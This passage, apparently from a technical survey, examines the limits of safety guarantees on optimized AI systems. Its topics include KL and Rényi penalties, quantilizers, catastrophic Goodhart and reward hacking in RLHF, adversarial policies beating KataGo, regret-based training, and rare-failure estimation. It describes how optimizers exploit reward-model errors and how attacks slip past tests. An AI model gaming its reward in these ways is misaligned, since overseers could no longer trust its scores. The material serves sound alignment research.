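A failure's rarity tightens this bound only logarithmically. If ε is one in a billion, log(1/ε) is about 20.7, so a divergence of 10 nats bounds the failure rate at about 0.52. An optimizer can reach that rate, since raising it from one in a billion to 51.6 per cent takes almost exactly 10 nats. One nat is enough for a failure rate of 5.9 per cent, and a tenth of a nat is enough for 0.68 per cent, almost seven million times the original rate.

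KL divergence is so permissive because it is an average. *Q* can make failures hundreds of millions of times more likely, at about 20 nats each, and halve the cost by failing only half the time. Rényi divergences give large ratios more weight. For an order α greater than 1,

$$D_\alpha(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_x Q(x)^{\alpha}P(x)^{1-\alpha},$$

and Hölder's inequality gives *Q*(*F*) ≤ (ε exp *D*_α)^((α−1)/α). As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, point out, the divergence approaches KL as α falls to 1 and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows. The same ten nats therefore buy very different guarantees.

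| What the ten nats limit | Bound on the failure rate when ε is one in a billion |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.52 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.0047 |
| Logarithm of the largest density ratio | 0.000022 |

A KL divergence leaves out information that the density ratio contains, which can make the KL bound very loose for best-of-*N*. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit of log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* on the divergence, which is about 5.9 nats for a thousand drafts. With 5.9 nats, the KL bound limits the probability of a one-in-a-million failure after selection to 0.48, although we already know from the density ratio that it is at most 0.001. The formula can also overstate the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) reports that, in tests on uniform distributions, the formula was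 accurate when *N* was much smaller than the number of possible answers. With only ten equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, however large *N* is.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, turned the density-ratio bound into a design for an agent. An ordinary maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility. A quantilizer ranks actions in the same way, then picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution, which might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, so for any cost *c* that is never negative,

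$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\ \le\ \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_P[c].$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no instruction to avoid causing a crash. Suppose ordinary trading would cause a crash with probability one in a million. An agent that samples from the top 1 per cent of ordinary trading strategies would then cause one with probability at most one in ten thousand. This limit holds even if the agent's designers never defined a crash or thought of one.

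The converse is also true. If an agent takes some action more than 1/*q* times as often as *P* does, then under a cost that only that action incurs, the agent's expected cost is more than 1/*q* times that of *P*. Limiting expected cost to 1/*q* times that of *P* for every possible cost is therefore the same as capping the density ratio at 1/*q*. Under this cap, an agent maximizes expected utility by putting as much probability as it can on the best actions, as a quantilizer does. Best-of-ten has the same cap as a 0.1-quantilizer, but its choices average the 91st percentile instead of the 95th.

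This guarantee limits how hard the agent may optimize. Suppose that the scores of trusted actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the score never understates an action's true value but overstates it by 0.01 on average. A quantilizer's average score is 1 − *q*/2, and the average overstatement is at most 0.01/*q*, so its average true value is at least 1 − *q*/2 − 0.01/*q*.

| Fraction *q* | Average score | Guaranteed true value |
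|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | about 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | −9.0 |

The guaranteed value is highest at a *q* of about 0.14. Selecting more strongly than that raises the score by at most 0.07, but makes the guaranteed value fall without limit.

The guarantee assumes that the score never understates an action's true value. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the score can understate that value by up to *c*, the guarantee drops by a further *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*, because understatements for some actions can offset large overstatements for others, which keeps the average error small. With *c* at 0.1, the guarantee of 0.86 in the table falls to about 0.25. If there is no limit on understatement, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Carey also shows that if the score never overstates by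 more than a fixed amount, either maximizing or imitating has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the trusted distribution. In a pinball game, for instance, the agent received the game's score as its reward, but Carey's measure of true performance penalized it for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and collects points. Agents trained to maximize the given reward exploited that reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The quantilizer was clearly better than plain imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, at a *q* of 0.01. It was somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey notes that the guarantee did not strictly cover the agents, because they had only samples from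 the trusted distribution and only approximated the quantilizer.

MIRI also acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated decisions. If an agent makes each action at most twice as likely at every step, a sequence of 20 actions can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. When each step causes a separate harm, the total expected harm still at most doubles. But when the harm comes from a pattern, such as a series of individually normal trades that together corner a market, 20 steps can make a one-in-a-million pattern almost certain. A language model writes its answers in hundreds or thousands of steps, so limiting how much more likely each word fragment can become gives almost no protection for the answer as a whole.

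### A penalty as an imagined opponent

Engineers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers with high reward *U*, subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original, or base, model. The training objective is

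$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\beta\,D(Q\|P),$$

where *P* is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Although the penalty is an average, the objective has an exact reading as a worst case. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that it equals the expected reward against an imagined opponent who can subtract an amount Δ(*x*) from the reward of each outcome, as long as

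$$\sum_x P(x)\,e^{\Delta(x)/\beta}\le 1.$$

For any change to the reward that meets this condition, the trained model's expected reward is at least as high as the penalised objective. Under the condition, the opponent can lower some rewards only if it raises others. In one of their examples, two actions have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, and the base model chooses each half the time. If β is 1, the best policy takes the better action 57 per cent of the time. The opponent's best reply lowers that action's reward by 0.14 and raises the other's by 0.16, so both are worth 0.96. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0.96, which is also the value of the penalised objective.

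The condition also limits which errors the guarantee covers. The opponent can lower the reward of *x* by at most β log(1/*P*(*x*)). For an outcome with a base probability of one in a billion, this limit is 20.7β. Suppose the outcome is a catastrophe and the reward model should have subtracted 1,000 for it. The guarantee can cover that error only if β is at least 48. With β that large, training could change the model's probabilities by only about 2 per cent if rewards otherwise differ by about 1.

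Brekelmans and colleagues' argument works for any convex penalty, so imagining an opponent does not by itself give a reason to prefer one penalty to another. The choice should depend on whether the opponent's options include the errors that real reward models make. A quantilizer's opponent may choose any non-negative cost function with a given average under *P*, so it can assign an enormous cost to a very rare outcome.

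### How accurate must a learned reward be?

Engineers check a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. If this average is *k* and every possible answer has a probability of at least *p* in those data, then the true value of the highest-scoring answer is at most *k*/*p* below that of the best answer. For the gap to be larger, the model would have to overrate the chosen answer and underrate the best one by more than *k*/*p* in total, which would push its average error above *k*.

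A sufficiently accurate reward model is therefore safe to maximize, but the accuracy it needs depends on the probability of the rarest answer. If that probability is one in a million, keeping the loss below 0.1 requires an average error below one in ten million. Language models have far rarer answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the number of possible sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) above 10²⁰⁰⁰, so some sequences must have probabilities below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

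At any accuracy that engineers can achieve in practice, a low average error can still allow a very bad result. If a reward model overrates an answer that appears once in a million samples by 1,000, that error adds only 0.001 to the average. A language model that maximizes this reward without a penalty would give that answer every time.

### Heavy tails and light tails

A KL penalty is meant to prevent this. Kwa and colleagues show that its success depends on the tails of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an extreme reward falls as the reward grows. They write the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer, which they call its utility, and *X* is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *t* falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *t*.

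They prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. In the proof, the policy raises the total probability of answers with rewards above a threshold *t* to *c*/*t*. This adds at least about *c* to the average reward, because each of these answers has a reward above *t*. The table gives the KL divergence for *c* = 10 with a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding *t* is 1/*t*³, and with an exponential tail, where that chance is *e*⁻ᵗ.

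| Threshold *t* | Share of answers above it after training | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy in the last row behaves like the base model except for about one answer in a million, which gets an enormous reward. Its average reward is about 15 higher than the base model's, and its divergence from the base model is almost zero.

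This is consistent with the bound on *Q*(*F*). The extreme answers are still rare, as the bound requires, but they account for most of the average reward. Limiting how often they occur cannot limit the average when rewards can be arbitrarily large.

Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The catastrophe in their theorem is that training achieves nothing, because if utility is light-tailed, a policy so close to the base model has almost the same average utility, however high its reward. If harm itself is heavy-tailed, the consequence is worse, because the same construction, applied to harm instead of reward, gives a policy very close to the base model with arbitrarily large average harm.

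The theorem applies to language models because they build an answer one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't require the error to be independent of utility. But it shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase the reward and the divergence together. They think the failure is more likely when engineers hold the divergence at a fixed level. Once the average reward is large, a model under that constraint can increase its reward more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by maintaining the quality of its other answers.

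Light-tailed errors can be harmless. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* to the power *U*/β, and this factor splits into one part for *V* and one for *X*. If the two are independent, training at a given β raises *V* as much as it would without the error, but part of the divergence comes from raising *X*. Suppose *V* follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Without any error, 10 nats would raise the average utility by 4.5. With an independent normal error, the gain is 3.2 if the error's standard deviation is 1, and 2 if it is 2. Kwa and colleagues conclude that utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They state only that the error must have light tails, but their argument needs tails thinner than every exponential. If the error has an exactly exponential tail, the multiplied probabilities have no finite sum once β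 is small enough, so there is no best policy.

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler optimizer, which, like a quantilizer, samples from the base model and keeps only answers with *U* above a threshold. They prove that if the error *X* is independent of the utility *V* and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the selected answers' average utility approaches the base model's as the threshold rises. An answer with an extreme reward then almost always has ordinary utility and an extreme error. So a quantilizer limits the harm from selecting on such a reward, but strong selection brings no benefit.

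### When errors depend on utility

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. In their counterexample, utility *V* is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when *V* is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward is light-tailed, and the error averages zero at every level of utility. But extreme rewards come almost entirely from answers with *V* between −1 and 1, because only those have errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average utility under strong selection as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because answers with higher utility need a smaller error to pass the threshold. Either way, average utility stops growing while the reward increases without limit.

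This may explain why Gao and colleagues (2023) found that if training moves a language model too far from its starting point, its performance on the true objective begins to fall even as the learned reward keeps rising. Light-tailed, independent errors would not cause such a decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers with the largest errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models in that experiment may have had heavier tails than the openly available ones.

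### What tails do real reward models have?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

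Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly, using an algorithm built to find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The best sequence had a reward of about 2.2, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about *e*⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that gave this answer 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from Llama, but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests also measured the tails of the reward, which are only indirect evidence about the tails of its error.

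Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they artificially altered the rewards in one experiment and used token sequences that exploit weaknesses in the reward model in another, where the attack itself produced heavy-tailed rewards. A reward model can therefore have light tails on ordinary text and heavy tails on text found by a search, so a test on ordinary text may not show which tails an optimizer will encounter.

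They propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead of KL. For the heavy-tailed policy in the last row of the table above, the divergence of order 2 (*D*₂) is about 20.7 nats, against 0.00003 for KL, so the limit would exclude that policy. When the chance of a reward above *t* falls roughly like exp(−*t*^θ), they prove that the gain in average reward grows no faster than the divergence to the power 1/θ. A similar bound holds for best-of-*N*, with log *N* in place of the divergence. For θ = ½, going from a thousand drafts to a million doubles log *N*, which roughly quadruples the bound. Their theorem does not cover tails as heavy as 1/*t*³, but for any reward with finite variance, a simpler inequality caps the gain at the base model's standard deviation multiplied by √(exp *D*₂ − 1), or about 1.3 standard deviations at one nat.

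The best policy under a Rényi limit gives no probability to answers whose reward *U* is below some threshold *t*, and multiplies the probability of the rest by a factor proportional to (*U* − *t*)^(1/(α−1)). As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and all the answers above the threshold get the same factor, so the policy becomes Taylor's quantilizer. Lower values of α bring it closer to the exponential weighting of KL training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, higher values of α inflated the learned reward less than KL did and kept it closer to a better measure of quality. But their theorems bound only the learned reward, and bad answers can still get modest rewards.

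Another option is to change the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but that clipping rewards can distort the goal. A trading agent whose rewards have a ceiling and a floor, for example, gets no extra reward for gains above the ceiling and no extra penalty for losses below the floor. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead describes a reward model adjusted so that it does not overrate unfamiliar answers. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better under a KL penalty, but the pessimistic model made the penalty unnecessary. This fits Carey's result that maximizing a score can have a good guarantee when the score never overstates by much. But the guarantee requires this to hold for every answer the optimizer can reach, and the experiment tested only the answers that its own training found.

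## Can the worst behaviour of a trained network be found or bounded?

Tests of a learned reward cover only the answers that one search found, and a different search may find worse ones. Researchers have studied this problem closely in the board game Go. The rules of Go define failure exactly, an opponent can only place stones or pass, and programs learn by playing against an opponent. If excellent average performance ever leads to good worst-case performance, it should in Go.

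### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure explores possible continuations before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and idealised versions of this process provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

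To see how far the real process falls short of the ideal, they trained a second program, the adversary, to beat one frozen version of KataGo. The adversary began with random weights and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not read the weights. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones that searched more.

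The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained another adversary against the patched program.

This adversary lures KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched version at ten million visits, it won 72 per cent. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

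The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it, which shows that it wins by exploiting a particular weakness in its target rather than by being better at Go. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves.

KataGo's record against ordinary opponents is an average over the opponents it usually meets, so the attack doesn't contradict it. The attack concerns exploitability, which measures how much the best possible opponent can gain against a fixed strategy. A successful adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability. An upper bound would need an argument that covers every opponent, and Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, which is too many to check.

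A discussion titled *Go has been un-solved* contains a plausible explanation, which its proposer rates as more than 70 per cent likely. A group of stones survives only while it has liberties, the empty points next to it. The network may have learned a simple rule that passes counts of liberties from each stone to its neighbours. Around a ring of stones, the rule could count the same liberties repeatedly. But it would be right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so training would have done little to replace it with a correct but more complicated rule. In singular learning theory, too, a simple solution can be favoured over an accurate one for a long time if the two differ only on rare inputs.

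### Defences and new attacks

The natural response is adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data so that the network learns to handle them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of adversarial training and one change of architecture.

KataGo's developers had already begun the first version in December 2022, when they started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions containing rings. They later raised this to a few tenths of a per cent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues retrained that adversary against a defended network, using 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent.

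The second version was trained in nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18 per cent of its games, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final network lost only a few per cent of its games against the adversaries from its training.

All the programs that had fallen to the ring attack probably used convolutional networks, which process the board through small local patches. Tseng and colleagues tested whether this architecture was responsible for the weakness by training a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can directly influence any other. It beat Go professionals in two games out of three.

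They then trained new adversaries against each defended network.

| Defended network | Attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
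| After nine rounds | Ring, by a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Attacks took more computing power to find, and some stopped working when the defender searched more, as in the row with 4 per cent. But the attackers usually needed far less computing power than the defenders. The adversary that made KataGo give away stones used 6 per cent as much as its victim, and the new adversary in the table's fifth row used less than 5 per cent.

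Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with a group of stones inside it that differed in size and arrangement. These differences matter little to a human player, but each variation could defeat a network that had learned to handle the others. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that defending against an attacker who adapts is much harder. They think full robustness may be possible with a large and varied enough collection of attacks. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

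Since then, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, have combined transformer layers with convolutional ones. Their network reduced the success rate of an existing ring adversary from 70 to 24 per cent, but networks in the earlier study also resisted existing adversaries and then lost to retrained ones. KataGo itself now has transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but no test against an adversary.

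Human players have also made progress through ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap, after months of studying it. In the deciding game he focused on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. The match is evidence about the gap in normal playing strength, but it doesn't show whether the ring weakness remains.

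### Training against the worst environment

An adversary can also choose the situations a system trains in. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to agents that learn the wrong goal, such as the coin-collecting agent that learned to move right. One of their environments resembles the mouse-and-cheese task described earlier, but is set in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". They call "go to the corner" a proxy goal, and a maze distinguishing if the mouse can lose reward by pursuing the proxy goal there.

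Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward over the training mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare it with minimizing the worst regret. If *V*(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π in maze θ, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Their first theorem shows how a policy with the wrong goal can still get a near-optimal average reward in training. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one training maze in a thousand is distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so if training can only get within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at this policy. Now suppose every maze after deployment is distinguishing and going to the corner costs more than 0.9 in each. The mouse then loses more than 0.9 on average. The density-ratio bound doesn't rule this out. Distinguishing mazes are a thousand times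 as common after deployment, so the bound on the loss is a thousand times 0.01, or 10, and the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

The second theorem is that, when the mouse can see the whole maze, a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε on average under any distribution of mazes. Some policy acts optimally in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and so at most ε on average. When the mouse can see only part of the maze, the bound is weaker, because even the best policy must do worse than optimally in some mazes.

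Using regret instead of reward avoids a problem with worst-case planning. An adversary that minimizes the mouse's reward can choose a maze in which the cheese is unreachable, from which the mouse learns nothing. Regret in that maze is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose it.

The first theorem shows that a policy with the wrong goal can pass, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that they do not model how likely training is to produce one. The second theorem assumes that training has come close to the best worst-case regret. That is much harder than coming equally close to the best average, since neglecting a single type of maze is enough to make the worst-case regret high.

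Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001 to 10 per cent in three environments. Ordinary training on randomly generated mazes learned the right goal only when the share reached about 10 per cent in two environments and about 1 per cent in the third. They also tested methods in which an adversary stores the mazes where the mouse's estimated regret is highest and trains the mouse on those. With the cheese usually in the corner, all of these methods learned the right goal when 1 per cent of the mazes were distinguishing, and some needed far fewer. The best method also made new mazes by randomly changing stored ones, and it could calculate the regret exactly. It learned the right goal in every environment at every share above zero.

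The methods failed for two reasons. An adversary that only stores mazes it has seen can't use distinguishing mazes that never appear. Randomly changing the mazes solved this, even when none of the originals were distinguishing, but it failed when the changes couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

The other reason was bad estimates of regret. Outside a simple grid world, nobody can calculate the best possible reward, so the adversary has to substitute the highest reward the mouse has ever obtained in that maze. In an environment with keys and chests, the mouse was unlikely to get high rewards by chance in the distinguishing mazes, so the estimated regret there was too low and the adversary chose those mazes too rarely. As a result, the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training.

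The study also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, but real reward functions may be wrong in rare situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that the approach will improve as AI systems do, because more capable systems should be better at finding situations with high regret. KataGo's self-play gives some reason for doubt, because the opponent became as strong as KataGo and still almost never built the rings that would have exposed the weakness. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversary might have found the rings sooner, because it looks specifically for the other player's mistakes, while a player in self-play tries to win by playing well.

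### Proofs about trained networks

If a search finds no bad behaviour, the network may be safe or the search may have been too weak. A proof could settle the question. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which is possible only when there are few of them. Suppose a network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. With twenty numbers there are about 10³⁶, which is too many to check.

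Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs of this kind for small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. They began with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's output in terms of what its parts compute. They then turned the explanation into a program, the verifier *V*, which takes the weights θ and an explanation *E* and returns a number that satisfies

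$$V(\theta,E)\le \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[M_\theta(x)\text{ is correct}\big],$$

where *M*_θ is the network and 𝒟 is a distribution of inputs. A wrong explanation makes the bound lower, but never makes it false. For example, if the explanation claims that the network always attends most to the largest number, the verifier has to check how far the weights allow exceptions and subtract them. The bound therefore also grades the explanation. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the result, more faithful explanations give tighter bounds and more efficient proofs.

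The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the remaining differences have no pattern that a proof could use, so the proof must assume that they all add up in the worst direction. If a hundred parts of a network each contribute an error of up to 0.01, the proof has to allow for a total of 1. If the errors are random and independent, their total is usually about 0.1 or less. A larger network has more such parts, so the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful.

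One suggestion is to relax the method so that it assumes typical errors instead of the worst ones. The bound would then be a well-founded estimate rather than a certainty, and it would depend on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. Such an assumption is a claim about what training usually produces.

Gross and colleagues studied one-layer, attention-only networks, which lack several components of ordinary language models. Even for these networks, they could not substantially shorten the part of the proof about how attention to a number affects the output. They also say that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new understanding.

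The proven accuracy is still an average over inputs. A proof of 99.9 per cent accuracy over the 16.8 million inputs above allows the network to fail on about 16,800 of them. Only a proof of 100 per cent accuracy would cover every input, and most tasks outside mathematics have no formula for the correct answer, which any proof of accuracy would need.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) addresses the missing formula by proposing three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may concern a probability, such as a limit on the chance of an accident.

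This approach is attractive because people can inspect an explicit world model more easily than a trained network. For a narrow system, such as a lift controller, engineers already have good models of the machinery. But a general assistant affects people, institutions and other software, and nobody has a mathematical model of these that is accurate enough to prove that an action is harmless. Even a correct proof would not cover kinds of harm that the model leaves out, just as an infra-Bayesian agent's guarantee covers only the environments in its set.

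The objection is stronger when a system searches many plans for the best one the verifier will accept, since the plan it chooses may pass because of an error in the world model. Supporters can respond by making the world model cautious, so that it allows for many possible effects wherever people are unsure. But too much caution would leave the verifier unable to approve anything useful.

### Estimating what sampling cannot see

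Developers may settle for an estimate of how often a network fails, as long as it works for very small probabilities. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that Christiano founded, calls this low-probability estimation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task as estimating

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big],$$

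where *M* is the network, 𝒟 is a stated distribution of inputs, and *C* is a formal test that gives 1 if an output shows the unwanted behaviour. Sampling works when the probability is well above one divided by the number of samples. Below that, nearly every sample shows nothing, so probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ look the same.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" studies a simple case in which a small language model always gives its most likely next token and the unwanted behaviour is one particular token. It compares two approaches. One, activation extrapolation, runs the network on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its activations or outputs, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the unwanted token would be the most likely. This can estimate the token's probability even if none of the inputs produces it, but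 the estimate depends on the fitted distribution being accurate far beyond the data.

Importance sampling instead draws inputs from another distribution *R*, chosen to make the behaviour common, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[F]=\mathbb E_{x\sim R}\left[\mathbf 1_F(x)\,\frac{\mathcal D(x)}{R(x)}\right].$$

Here *F* is the set of inputs that cause the behaviour, and **1**_F(*x*) is 1 if *x* is in *F* and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tenth of the inputs from *R* cause the behaviour, and each of these is a hundred million times less likely under 𝒟 than under *R*. The estimate is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁸, or one in a billion, and needs only a few hundred samples.

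Both approaches beat ordinary sampling in the tests, and importance sampling did best. But it depends on a search for inputs that cause the behaviour. The estimate omits any way of causing the behaviour that is unrelated to those the search finds, and it will usually be zero if the search finds none.

Adversarial training can correct a failure only after an attacker has found an input that causes it, so Wu and Hilton are interested in estimating the probability of failure without needing such an input. With a good enough estimate, developers could train the network to reduce that estimate, including the part due to inputs nobody has found. Wu and Hilton see this as a generalisation of adversarial training, and say it needs better estimators than the existing ones.

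*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes up the same single-token task for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Its estimator splits a rare event into a sequence of less rare ones. It gives each input a score that rises as the input gets closer to causing the behaviour, and sets a series of levels *s*₁ < *s*₂ < … < *s*ₖ, the last of which is the event itself. Then

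$$\Pr[S\ge s_k]=\Pr[S\ge s_1]\;\Pr[S\ge s_2\mid S\ge s_1]\cdots\Pr[S\ge s_k\mid S\ge s_{k-1}].$$

If each factor is about a tenth, nine of them multiply to a probability of one in a billion. A thousand inputs per level, nine thousand in all, would estimate each factor reasonably well, whereas random testing would need about three billion inputs to have a good chance of seeing the event once. The method generates each level's inputs from those that reached the previous level, so it needs a score that improves gradually as inputs get closer to causing a failure.

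The same work proposes a better loss for grading estimators of such small probabilities. Squared error hardly registers the difference between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Squared error on logarithms does, but it rewards estimates that are too low. Suppose the evidence makes a probability equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The chance of failure on the next input is the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the estimate that minimizes the expected squared error on logarithms is 10⁻⁷, fifty times lower. The proposed loss is a proper scoring rule, so reporting the average gives the best expected score.

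### Forecasting from a test to a deployment

Wu and Hilton estimate the probability of one token under an artificial distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues estimate larger probabilities for more realistic, general classes of behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions. Their misuse forecasts were mostly within a factor of ten of the true risk.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random draws. They give each query a score of −log(−log *p*), where *p* is its elicitation probability, and assume that the number of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. The highest score then grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so −log *p* for the worst query falls by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

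The table gives an invented example in which that factor is two thirds.

| Queries | −log *p* for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 3.6 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 9.3% |

A test with 1,000 queries is enough to estimate the first two rows, because the tenth-worst query reasonably approximates the worst of a hundred. The other rows depend on the assumption about the tail. In this example, no query in the test produced the behaviour more than once in three thousand attempts, but the forecast is that one query in a million would produce it about once in eleven attempts.

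The assumption has to hold for queries that nobody has tried. Suppose one type of query, such as those containing a particular code word, always causes the behaviour but appears only once in ten million queries. A test of a thousand queries will almost certainly miss it, and the results will give no sign that it exists. The Go programs had a weakness of roughly this kind. They had played a very large number of games against themselves, but a forecast based on ordinary games would not have predicted that another program could beat them almost every time.

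### Failures that no efficient test can find

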